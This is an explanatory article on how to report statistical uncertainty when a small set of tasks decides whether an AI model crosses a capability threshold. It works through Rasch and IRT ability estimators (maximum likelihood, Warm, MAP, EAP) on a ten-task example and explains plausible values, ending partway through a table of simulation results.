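# Reporting uncertainty when a small test decides whether an AI model crosses a threshold

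## What does it mean for a model to cross a threshold on a small test?

A capability threshold is a level of skill, in an area such as hacking or AI research, at which an AI developer has committed to act, for instance by guarding the model more closely or holding back its release. The developer or an outside evaluator tests whether a new model has reached that level. Often no more than a few dozen of the test's tasks bear on the question, and someone has to decide from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

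Declaring a model below a threshold that it has reached is a miss, and declaring it above one that it has not reached is a false alarm. When a test has few tasks, luck alone can produce either error. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a guide to safety testing from the security firm Pattern Labs, that overlooking a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks. A test that is too strict restricts useful models for no reason, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real danger turns up.

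### Why the tests are small

Tests of high-end capabilities mostly consist of tasks for agents, which are models that have tools and work through many steps on their own. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making such tests cheaper, attributes both their cost and their realism to the way the model reads files, runs commands and changes its approach when something fails. Still, these tests are not always prohibitively expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, or roughly $190 each, in a study whose benchmarks include one with 45 tasks and another with 89.

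Good tasks are probably scarcer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and timing people on them took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of skilled work. One of that paper's authors, commenting under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is one of METR's task collections), wrote that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the human timings had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete.

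The total number of tasks also overstates how many help measure a strong model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with it. METR has since added far longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but its write-up of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

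Borrowing public tasks doesn't help much, because a model may have been trained on them. Gekker and colleagues want tasks that are new, or old ones so heavily disguised that recognising them would be harder than solving them. They also warn that many poor tasks are about as uninformative as a single excellent one. An evaluator who has a full suite may run only part of it to save money. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays public results for pairs of agents and describes how running the same fraction of the tasks can support a decision in one case but, in another, save money while sampling the wrong groups of tasks.

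### The threshold, the cut score and the result

A model crosses a threshold when a condition is met in the world outside the test, not when it gets a certain score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one such threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. No set of tasks measures that directly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have steps in place by then to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development.

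A test can have a cut score, a point on its own scale that stands for the threshold. The observed result, say seven tasks solved out of ten, is what one system happened to do on one occasion, and is distinct from both the threshold and the cut score.

Gekker and colleagues show how much a test's threshold can differ from the worry behind it. They imagine an official deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. From that worry they derive a capability, which is moving from machine to machine inside a network while still able to run malicious code. They then set the level of that capability at code that spreads and does damage 10% of the time. They want experts to agree on the level while designing the test, because arguing about it does much more harm once the results are in.

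Chance can put a model's result above or below the cut score, and we can use statistics to estimate the size of this effect. How well the cut score matches the threshold depends on whether the tasks resemble the danger, and adding a thousand more tasks of the same kind would not improve that match.

A cut score is a judgement. Education has a formal procedure for making it, called a standard-setting study. In the common Angoff method, a panel of subject experts estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The cut score is the sum of the panel's average estimates for each question. For AI models, the developer or its expert advisers often choose a cut score without a formal procedure. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), recommends plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and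 finding the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, for example 10%. The company defends this as a good intuitive marker, which seems fair, but the choice of 10% is still a judgement.

### One system is not a population

Much of the statistics of testing was developed for groups. Suppose a survey estimates the ability of 10,000 pupils, and each estimate is typically off by 0.8 on some scale. If the errors are independent, the high ones largely cancel the low ones, and the group average is off by only about 0.8/√10,000, or 0.008. A survey can therefore produce an excellent national average even when its estimates for individual children are very imprecise.

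A threshold decision concerns one system, so there is nothing to cancel against. The whole 0.8 stays.

Some errors don't cancel even in a group, because they push every result in the same direction, as an ambiguous question does, but a trend can survive them too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is tolerable when estimating how fast the field is moving, but not when deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

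### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch curve

To reason about the error one needs a model of how successes come about. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of such models from educational testing. An item is one scored question or task. Each system has an ability, written θ, which nobody observes, and each item has a difficulty, written b, on the same scale. The simplest member of the family, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives the probability of success as

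P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The system's chance of success on an item depends only on the difference between its ability and the item's difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is a convention. The system succeeds half the time when the two are equal, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

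*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the same formula to language models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the work into a calibration phase, which estimates the items' properties from many systems' answers, and a second phase, which tests a new system on those items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that evaluators may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models for calibration, so the difficulty estimates can be much less precise than those for a large human exam. It also cautions that "ability" means performance within one benchmark's domain and testing protocol, not general intelligence.

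The curve also shows that a system's reported level depends heavily on a convention like Irregular's 10%. Under the Rasch model, a system succeeds 10% of the time on tasks 2.2 units above its ability and 80% of the time on tasks 1.4 units below it. If two evaluators had identical data, and one read off the level at 10% and the other at 80%, their results for the same system would differ by 3.6 units.

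Real items differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a slope, a, also known as the item's discrimination:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 this is the Rasch curve. With a = 2, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time instead of 73%, and a system one unit below succeeds 12% of the time instead of 27%.

METR's time horizon is closely related to the two-parameter curve. The formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amount to a success probability of 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) on a task that takes a person time t, where h is the model's 50% horizon. On a logarithmic scale this is the two-parameter curve, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. However, METR fits a separate slope β for each AI model, not for each task. If β is 1, the horizon at 80% reliability is a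 quarter of the horizon at 50%.

A model that "succeeds half the time" may still get the same result on a given task every time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved around a third every time, failed around a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. Much of the randomness in the curve therefore comes from which tasks the test happens to contain, so running the same ten tasks ten times is not equivalent to testing a hundred different tasks.

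### Ten tasks, seven solved

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model ten tasks with difficulties −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The difficulties are known, the Rasch model holds, and experts have set the cut score at θ = 1. The AI model solves seven tasks. Real cases are more complicated in each of these respects, but this one is small enough to work through by hand.

An ability of 1 means little without the corresponding success rates. The table gives the probability of success on each task for a system well below the cut score, one exactly at it, and one well above.

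| Task difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 1 (cut score) | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Expected number solved | 5.0 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

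A system exactly at the cut score solves 6.8 of the ten tasks on average. An Angoff panel that pictured such a system and judged every task correctly would also arrive at 6.8. The model solved seven, so it nominally crosses the threshold, but by only 0.2 tasks. The score of a system at the cut score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 tasks, so such a system could easily score six, seven or eight.

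The table also shows why easy tasks add so little information here. Between ability 1 and ability 2, the success rate on the easiest task rises from 95% to 98%, a difference that one attempt is very unlikely to reveal. On the task of difficulty 1.5, it rises from 38% to 62%.

The likelihood of an ability is the probability of the observed answers if the system had that ability. It is the product of P for each solved task and 1 − P for each failed one, across all ten tasks. This product is correct only if, at a given ability, success on one task doesn't change the probability of success on another. If the seven solved tasks were the seven easiest, the likelihood is 0.016 at ability 0, 0.048 at ability 1 and 0.027 at ability 2. At ability 0.5, which is below the cut score, it is 0.035.

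Which seven tasks the model solved turns out not to matter for comparing abilities. Under the Rasch model the likelihood of any particular set of seven successes is proportional to

exp(7θ) / [(1 + exp(θ − b₁)) × … × (1 + exp(θ − b₁₀))]

and the only trace of the answers in it is the number 7. A stranger set of successes, with hard tasks solved and easy ones failed, makes the likelihood smaller at every ability by the same factor. (Under the two-parameter model the choice of tasks would matter, since solving a steep item counts for more.) The answers therefore favour ability 1 over ability 0 by about three to one, but over ability 0.5 by only 1.4 to one. These ratios compare how well different abilities explain the answers. They are not yet probabilities that the model has those abilities, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about which abilities were plausible before the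 test.

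## How is one system's ability estimated from a few answers?

The likelihood ranks abilities by how well they fit the seven successes, but an evaluator usually wants one number to compare with the cut score. Four methods of estimating it are common. Maximum likelihood and Warm's weighted likelihood need only the answers and the task difficulties. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) and expected a posteriori (EAP) estimation also need a prior, a distribution of ability assumed before the test. The four estimates nearly agree on a long test, but on the ten-task test some are above the cut score and others are below it.

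### The ability that best explains the answers

The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the likelihood peaks. Taking logarithms turns the product of ten probabilities into a sum and leaves the peak where it was. With x = 1 for a solved task and x = 0 for a failed one, the log likelihood is

log L(θ) = Σ [x log P(θ) + (1 − x) log(1 − P(θ))]

At the peak its slope is zero. Under the Rasch model the slope works out as the number of tasks solved minus the number expected, so the estimate is the solution of

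Σ [x − P(θ)] = 0

The estimated ability is the one at which the expected score equals the observed score. A system at ability 1 solves 6.81 of the ten tasks on average, so a score of 7 gives an estimate slightly above 1.

Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* gives the usual way to find the maximum likelihood estimate, the Newton-Raphson method. Each step changes the ability estimate by the gap between the observed and expected scores, divided by the rate at which the expected score rises with ability. At ability 1 the gap is 0.19 tasks and the rate is 1.68 tasks per unit, so the first step is about 0.12. The second step is tiny, and the final estimate is 1.12, which is above the cut score.

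### Information and the standard error

The rate of 1.68 tasks per unit also determines how precise the estimate is. Its name is the test information, and under the Rasch model it is

I(θ) = Σ P(θ)(1 − P(θ))

With unequal slopes, each term also carries a factor a². The standard error of the ability estimate is

SE = 1/√I(θ)

The variance of the number of tasks solved is Σ P(1 − P), which is also the information, I. An error of one task in the score moves the estimate by about 1/I units, so the variance of the estimate is about I × (1/I)², or 1/I. The standard error is the square root of that, about 1/√I. At an ability of 1.12, the information is 1.64 and the standard error is 0.78.

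Each task contributes P(1 − P) to the information about a system's ability, where P is the system's chance of success. This contribution is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is even, and falls to 0.045 when the task's difficulty is three units below the system's ability. For a system of ability 1, it therefore takes about 55 tasks of difficulty −2 to estimate ability as precisely as ten tasks of difficulty 1 do. The table compares the standard errors from three ten-task tests.

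| True ability | The example's ten tasks | Ten tasks of difficulty 1 | Ten tasks of difficulty −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 3.88 |

Ten Rasch tasks cannot give a standard error below 0.63. Setting every task's difficulty at the cut score achieves that minimum, but this only modestly reduces the error compared with the example's spread-out tasks. Tasks that are far too easy raise the error much more than spreading out the difficulties does, and a benchmark's tasks gradually become too easy as models improve.

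Classical test theory, the older approach, gives every score in a population the same standard error of measurement. In item response theory, the error varies from score to score, as Dexterities' *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018) explains. So an error bar that is right for the typical model on a benchmark can be much too narrow for the strongest model, which is often the one that may or may not have crossed the threshold.

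The formula 1/√I is an approximation that improves as the test gets longer. *Parametric bootstrapping of standard errors for the ability parameter in IRT models* warns that information is not a reliable guide to precision when there are few items. Wang and Vispoel (1998), in *Properties of Ability Estimation Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the previous answers, and found that the information-based standard errors for maximum likelihood were smaller than the actual ones. The standard error of 0.78 is therefore approximate and may be too small.

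### Warm's correction

Maximum likelihood estimates also tend to be slightly too extreme. In the example, scores of 6, 7 and 8 give estimates of 0.54, 1.12 and 1.79. Starting from 7, one more success raises the estimate by 0.67, but one more failure lowers it by only 0.58, because the test provides less information toward the top of the scale. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimates are therefore too high for a strong system and too low for a weak one.

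The psychometrician Frederic Lord worked out the approximate size of this bias in 1983. For Rasch items it is

bias = −J/(2I²), where J = Σ P(1 − P)(1 − 2P)

J is negative for a system that finds most of the tasks easy, which makes the bias positive. Warm (1985), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory*, built the correction into the estimation itself. Warm's estimate is the solution of

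Σ [x − P(θ)] + J(θ)/(2I(θ)) = 0

Warm proved that the weighted likelihood estimate is less biased than the maximum likelihood estimate and has the same variance on long tests. In the ten-task example, the weighted estimate is 1.05, which remains just above the cut score, and its standard error is still 0.78.

Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, checked the correction by exact calculation instead of simulation. For a test of 25 Rasch items spaced 0.2 units apart, Linacre computed the estimate from each of the 33,554,432 possible sets of answers and weighted it by the probability of that set. The bias of maximum likelihood stayed below 0.1 for abilities within two units of the test's centre and reached 0.23 at worst, compared with a standard error of about 0.5. The correction worked on tests of seven items or more, so Warm's method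 is safe to use on ten tasks. But the bias it corrects is much smaller than the random error, and matters here only because the score is so close to the threshold.

### Adding a prior

Suppose the evaluator assumes, before seeing any answers, that the system's ability θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior distribution is the usual default in educational testing, though it may not suit an AI model. Multiplying the prior density f(θ) by the likelihood of the observed answers, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior distribution. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the value of θ where the posterior density is highest.

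Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, sets out a single equation that covers maximum likelihood, Warm's estimate and MAP. Under the Rasch model it reduces to

Σ [x − P(θ)] + r(θ) = 0

The extra term r(θ) is zero for maximum likelihood and J/(2I) for Warm's estimate. For MAP it is the slope of the log prior, which for a standard normal prior is simply −θ. The MAP estimate is then the ability at which the expected score plus the ability itself equals 7. At 0.70 the expected score is 6.30, and the two add up to 7.00. The estimate is 0.70, below the cut score. (With a flat prior the slope is zero everywhere, and MAP is the same as maximum likelihood.)

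The move from 1.12 to 0.70 is an example of shrinkage, and it is close to a weighted average. Treat the likelihood as a bell curve centred on 1.12. Its weight is the information, 1.64. The prior is centred on 0, and its weight is one divided by its variance, which is 1. The combined estimate is

(1.64 × 1.12 + 1 × 0)/(1.64 + 1) ≈ 0.70

and its standard deviation is about 1/√2.64, or 0.62. The answers get 62% of the weight and the prior gets 38%. Each task in this test supplies 0.164 units of information on average, so the prior counts for as much as six more tasks would.

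The prior carries as much weight as six tasks, so it affects the estimate much more on a ten-task test than on a hundred-task test. Suppose the test had ten tasks at each of the ten listed difficulties and the model solved 70 out of 100, the same success rate as before. Maximum likelihood would still give 1.12, but MAP would give 1.05, and the model would now be above the cut score by either method.

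### The mean of the posterior

The EAP estimate is the mean of the posterior distribution instead of its peak:

EAP = ∫ θ L(θ) f(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) f(θ) dθ

These integrals have no neat solution for a Rasch test. In 1981 Bock and Aitkin proposed a numerical shortcut known as quadrature, which replaces the continuous scale with a modest number of points. A year later Bock and Mislevy, in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, set out its advantages for adaptive testing. The method has six steps:

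1. Choose equally spaced abilities. Bock and Mislevy used points up to three standard deviations either side of the prior mean.
2. Give each point a weight equal to the prior density there, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. At each point, add the log probabilities of the observed answers, then exponentiate the sum to get the likelihood.
4. Multiply each weight by its likelihood, and divide by the total of these products. The results are the posterior probabilities of the points.
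5. Multiply each ability by its posterior probability and add up. The sum is the EAP estimate.
6. Average the squared distances from the EAP estimate, using the same probabilities, and take the square root. This is the posterior standard deviation.

Seven points are enough to compute the posterior by hand. The likelihoods below assume the model solved the seven easiest tasks, but solving any other seven would give the same posterior.

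| Ability | Prior weight | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | Posterior probability | Ability × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.0163 | 0.0065 | 0.328 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.0480 | 0.0116 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.0270 | 0.0015 | 0.074 | 0.147 |
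| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0046 | 0.0000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The last column adds up to 0.73. Halving the spacing changes the estimate to 0.72, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.61, and finer grids don't change either figure. Bock and Mislevy also applied Sheppard's correction, which adjusts the variance for the gaps between points, but these figures omit it. They suggested about 80 points for precise tests. More recently, Fu, Ho and Tan, in *Item Parameter Estimation of the 2PL IRT Model With Fixed Ability Estimates*, used 61 points between −6 and 6 and kept the whole set of posterior probabilities instead of reducing it to a mean.

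EAP does not require a search for a peak, and after each new answer the computer only has to add one more logarithm at each point. This speed was a serious advantage in 1982, but it no longer matters for a test of ten tasks, so the reasons to use EAP now are statistical.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

| Method | Estimate, seven solved | Standard error or posterior SD | Estimate, all ten solved |
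|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.12 | 0.78 | infinite |
| Warm | 1.05 | 0.78 | 3.76 |
| MAP | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.88 |
| EAP | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.93 |

With a cut score of 1, an evaluator would declare the threshold crossed under maximum likelihood or Warm's method, but not under MAP or EAP. Under the Rasch model, all four estimates rise with the number of items solved, so they would rank any group of systems in the same order. But the pass mark is seven successes for the two methods without a prior and eight for MAP and EAP, which then give estimates of 1.07 and 1.10.

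The gap of 0.4 between the maximum likelihood and EAP estimates is only about half the standard error. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.6 around the maximum likelihood estimate, and from −0.5 to 1.9 around the EAP estimate. Both intervals extend well to either side of the cut score, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other when reported with their intervals.

The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the same system took many equivalent tests, while the posterior standard deviation describes how widely the plausible abilities are spread, given these answers and the prior. The posterior standard deviation is smaller here because it includes the prior's information. Bock and Mislevy considered the two practically interchangeable once an adaptive test had reached 20 items, but with ten tasks the difference is still visible.

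### Full marks and zero

If a system solves all ten tasks, the likelihood is the product of ten success probabilities that all keep rising with ability, so it has no peak and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. If the system solves none, the estimate is minus infinity. The information shrinks toward zero as ability goes to either extreme, so the standard error is infinite in both cases.

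Analysts who still need a number have to choose one themselves. In the simulations described below, Sinharay limited the estimate to between -4 and 4, while Linacre replaced a score of 25 out of 25 with 24.7. Warm's estimate is finite at full marks, but its value of 3.76 is well above the hardest task's difficulty of 2.

EAP gives 1.93 for a perfect score and −1.93 for a score of zero, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.67. The answers alone put no upper limit on the ability of a system that got everything right. A system of ability 3 solves all ten tasks 41% of the time, and one of ability 5 does so 88% of the time, so a perfect score fits ability 5 better than ability 3. Only the prior makes 5 implausible. When a model gets every task right, its EAP estimate therefore depends a good deal on the assumed population and gives little information about how far the model's ability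 exceeds what the test can measure.

Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, found the problem in real data from an easy five-item test, where 32% of the examinees had a maximum likelihood estimate at one end of the scale. On Choi's scale, which runs from 0 to 100% of mastery, the same perfect score led to an estimate of 67% under EAP, 75% under MAP and 100% under maximum likelihood.

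### How the methods perform in simulations

A simulation can measure an estimator's error because its designer knows the true ability, which is unknown in a real test. An estimator is biased if its average over many tests differs from the true ability. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. The root mean squared error reflects both, since its square is the squared bias plus the variance.

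Laurencelle and Germain (2011), in *Les estimateurs de capacité dans la théorie des réponses aux items*, simulated tests of 11, 31 and 101 items, with difficulties spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5 and slopes averaging 1. For each test length, they generated 10,000 sets of answers at each of 71 true abilities. Of the two prior-based methods, MAP and EAP, they reported only MAP because the two sets of estimates correlated above 0.9999.

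| Items | Average MAP estimate, true ability 1 | Average MAP estimate, true ability 2 | Scatter of MAP | Scatter of Warm's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 31 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With 11 items, MAP pulled its estimates of a system's ability almost halfway to the prior mean. Its estimates also varied only half as much as Warm's, which had hardly any bias. At a true ability of 1, the figures in the table give a root mean squared error of roughly 0.65 for MAP and about 0.9 for Warm's method. MAP had the smaller error for all abilities within 1.7 units of the prior mean, and Warm's method had the smaller error beyond that. For the longer tests, the crossover was at 1.6 units, and about 89% of a standard normal population lies within that distance of the mean.

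Laurencelle and Germain also measured how often an estimate fell within half a unit of the true value, averaged over such a population. With 11 items, the rate was 55% for MAP and 43% for Warm's method; with 101 items, it was 94% and 93%. The choice of estimator therefore matters on a short test, but even the better one was off by more than half a unit nearly half the time.

Other simulations mostly agree. Sinharay simulated tests of 12, 60, 240 and 1,200 items, with 100,000 repetitions for each of five true abilities. On the shortest tests, the average estimates were often visibly off. All four methods converged on the true ability as the test grew, but MAP and EAP needed much longer tests, especially for abilities far from the prior mean. Wang and Vispoel likewise found that maximum likelihood had less bias than the methods that use a prior, but a larger overall error. They also found that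 the posterior standard deviation was an accurate guide to the actual error, and that EAP performed best of the three prior-based methods they tried.

Bock and Mislevy's own results are more favourable to EAP. They simulated 100 adaptive tests at each ability from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.2, stopping each test at a preset posterior standard deviation. When they stopped at 0.3 or lower, the bias was at most about 0.1 for 95% of the population. But every item was chosen to suit the current ability estimate, and when guessing was possible, half of the tests needed more than about 24 items to reach 0.3. Bock and Mislevy measure reliability as one minus the posterior variance, so their favourable result holds at a reliability of about 0.9, whereas the ten-task example has 0.63. Their paper is good evidence for EAP on well-targeted tests of 25 or 30 items, but weak evidence for using it on ten fixed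 tasks.

### The case for EAP, and the trouble with it at a cut score

No other estimator has a lower average squared error over a population that matches the prior. The proof takes one line. For any number t that one might report, the expected squared error under the posterior is

posterior variance + (t − posterior mean)²

which is smallest when t is the mean. In the example, reporting 0.72 gives an expected squared error of 0.37. Reporting 1.12 adds 0.4², for a total of 0.53. Along with this guarantee, EAP gives a finite estimate for every possible score and a measure of spread that holds up on short tests. Those are good reasons for it to be a default.

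The guarantee concerns an average over the population, however, and EAP estimates for systems far from the prior mean are biased toward it. In educational testing this often does little harm. Bock and Mislevy argue that personnel decisions based on EAP are fair as long as the candidates have the same prior and equally precise tests, since any bias is then the same for all of them. Briggs scored 1,500 students on 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test and found a correlation of 0.99 between the maximum likelihood and EAP estimates, leaving out the few infinite ones, so the ranking barely changed. But the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.16 under maximum likelihood and 0.92 under EAP, so fewer students would pass a high fixed mark under EAP.

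A capability threshold is fixed, so EAP's bias in one system's score is not offset by the same bias in a competitor's. With the prior mean at 0 and the cut score at 1, EAP makes the test harder to pass. On the ten-task test, a system needs a true ability of about 1.6 for its average EAP estimate to reach 1. This leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, a trade-off nobody chose if EAP was just the software's default. A prior centred above the cut score would have the opposite effect.

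Laurencelle and Germain object that the average estimate for one unchanging test taker depends on the length of the test. In their results a system of ability 2 averages 1.11 on 11 items and 1.85 on 101. An evaluator who runs a small part of a suite to save money would therefore tend to report a lower ability for a strong model than one who runs all of it. Repetition doesn't help if one simply averages the scores. Laurencelle and Germain averaged the estimates from four similar tests, and while the scatter halved, the bias stayed where it was. (Combining all the answers in one posterior does reduce the bias, because the prior then enters only once.)

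Bock and Mislevy note that dividing the estimate's distance from the prior mean by the reliability removes most of the bias caused by shrinkage. In the example, this gives 0.72/0.63, or about 1.15, which puts the model back above the cut score. However, the correction increases the average error, which EAP is meant to minimise.

Laurencelle and Germain reject EAP because of this bias. They argue that a test is meant to locate one particular person, and that tying the estimate to an arbitrary population defeats that purpose. They recommend Warm's method instead. But "bias" here means the average error over many tests of a system whose true ability is known, whereas an evaluator knows only the score. If systems came from a standard normal distribution, those that solved seven of these ten tasks would have an average ability of 0.72, not 1.12. On that assumption, EAP is right on average for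 any score, and maximum likelihood is too high for every score above five. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the prior describes the population the system came from. It may do so quite well for a pupil from a large, well-studied population, but the standard normal default has no such support for a new AI model, which is a single system and probably more capable than earlier ones.

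## What are plausible values, and can they be used for a single system?

Plausible values are random draws from a test taker's posterior distribution. EAP reduces that distribution to its mean, but a set of draws keeps its spread. Education researchers invented plausible values to describe populations, and their guides warn against using them as individual scores. A single draw is useless for judging one AI model, but a large set describes that model's posterior quite well, including the probability that its ability is at or above the cut score, which matters most for a threshold decision.

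### A survey in which no pupil gets a score

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) reports what groups of pupils know and does not score individual pupils. Such surveys need to cover a whole subject without testing any pupil for long. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy imagine a mathematics survey with 270 minutes of questions. The questions are in six blocks, and each pupil gets two. The survey covers the whole subject but measures each pupil imprecisely.

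According to *The Role of Plausible Values in Large-Scale Surveys* (Wu, 2005), Mislevy, Sheehan, Beaton and Johnson developed plausible values to analyse the 1983–84 NAEP data. They built on Donald Rubin's multiple imputation, a method for surveys in which some people leave questions blank. The analyst fills each gap with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the rest of the data, and repeats this to produce several complete data sets. Comparing the results across these data sets shows how much they depend on the missing answers.

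*Inferences about Latent Populations from Complex Samples* (Mislevy, 1985) treated ability as a question that every respondent had left blank. R. Darrell Bock, Mislevy's co-author on EAP, had the idea of applying Rubin's method to testing, and Mislevy thanks him for it in *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples* (1991).

The number of draws per pupil is mostly a convention. Five was usual for a long time, though Wu found little support for that number in the literature. PISA, the OECD's international survey of pupils, moved to ten in 2015, according to *IDB analyzer help*, and NAEP saves twenty. NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* explains that one could calculate any statistic directly from the estimated distribution of ability. NAEP publishes draws instead so that outside researchers can use ordinary statistical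 software.

### Making a draw

Mislevy's 1985 procedure starts from the same grid as EAP:

1. Compute the posterior probability of each ability on an equally spaced grid. Mislevy used steps of 0.25.
2. Treat each grid point as the centre of a block, and keep a running total of the probabilities from the lowest ability upward.
3. Pick a random number between 0 and 1. The draw falls in the first block whose running total exceeds it.
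4. Pick a second random number to decide where in the block the draw falls.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each further draw.

For the model that solved seven of the ten tasks, with the standard normal prior and steps of 0.5, the blocks are as follows.

| Centre of block | Posterior probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or lower | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| −0.5 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 0.164 | 0.212 |
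| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.523 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.816 |
| 1.5 | 0.141 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.994 |
| 2.5 or higher | 0.006 | 1.000 |

Suppose the first random number is 0.61. The running total passes 0.61 in the block centred on 1, which extends from 0.75 to 1.25. If the second number is 0.30, the draw is 30% of the way along that block, at 0.90. If the two numbers were 0.97 and 0.50 instead, the draw would be 2.00. Both draws are valid plausible values for the same system and the same answers, though 0.90 is below the cut score and 2.00 is far above it.

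### Why draws describe a population better than best guesses do

Imagine a very large number of AI systems whose abilities really do follow the standard normal distribution, and give them all the ten-task test. Their true abilities have a variance of 1. Their EAP scores have a variance of only 0.63, because EAP pulls everyone toward the middle. The missing part is the uncertainty that remains about each system after the test:

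variance of ability = variance of EAP scores + average posterior variance

1 = 0.63 + 0.37

A draw is the EAP score plus random noise whose variance is the posterior variance. Replacing each EAP score with one draw therefore restores the missing 0.37 in variance.

The difference matters when counting how many systems reach a cut score, such as an ability of 1. In this population, 16% of systems have a true ability of 1 or more. Only systems that solve at least eight tasks get an EAP score of 1 or more, and they make up 13%. With maximum likelihood or Warm's method, seven successes are enough, so 26% would reach the cut. Apart from sampling error, 16% of plausible values would be 1 or more.

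Von Davier and colleagues give an example in which twenty basketball players from one school take ten free throws each. The standard deviation of the players' true success rates was 9.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of the raw scores was 17.6 points, because luck spreads them out. The best guesses, which combined each player's score with the school's average, had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Two sets of random draws had standard deviations of 10.1 and 10.0 points.

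Wu measured the effect by simulating 2,000 pupils a hundred times. The true variance of their abilities was 1, and the table gives the variance of the estimates.

| Test | Maximum likelihood | Warm | EAP | One draw per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 20 items, much too easy | 1.66 | 1.33 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 3 items | 2.35 | 1.95 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

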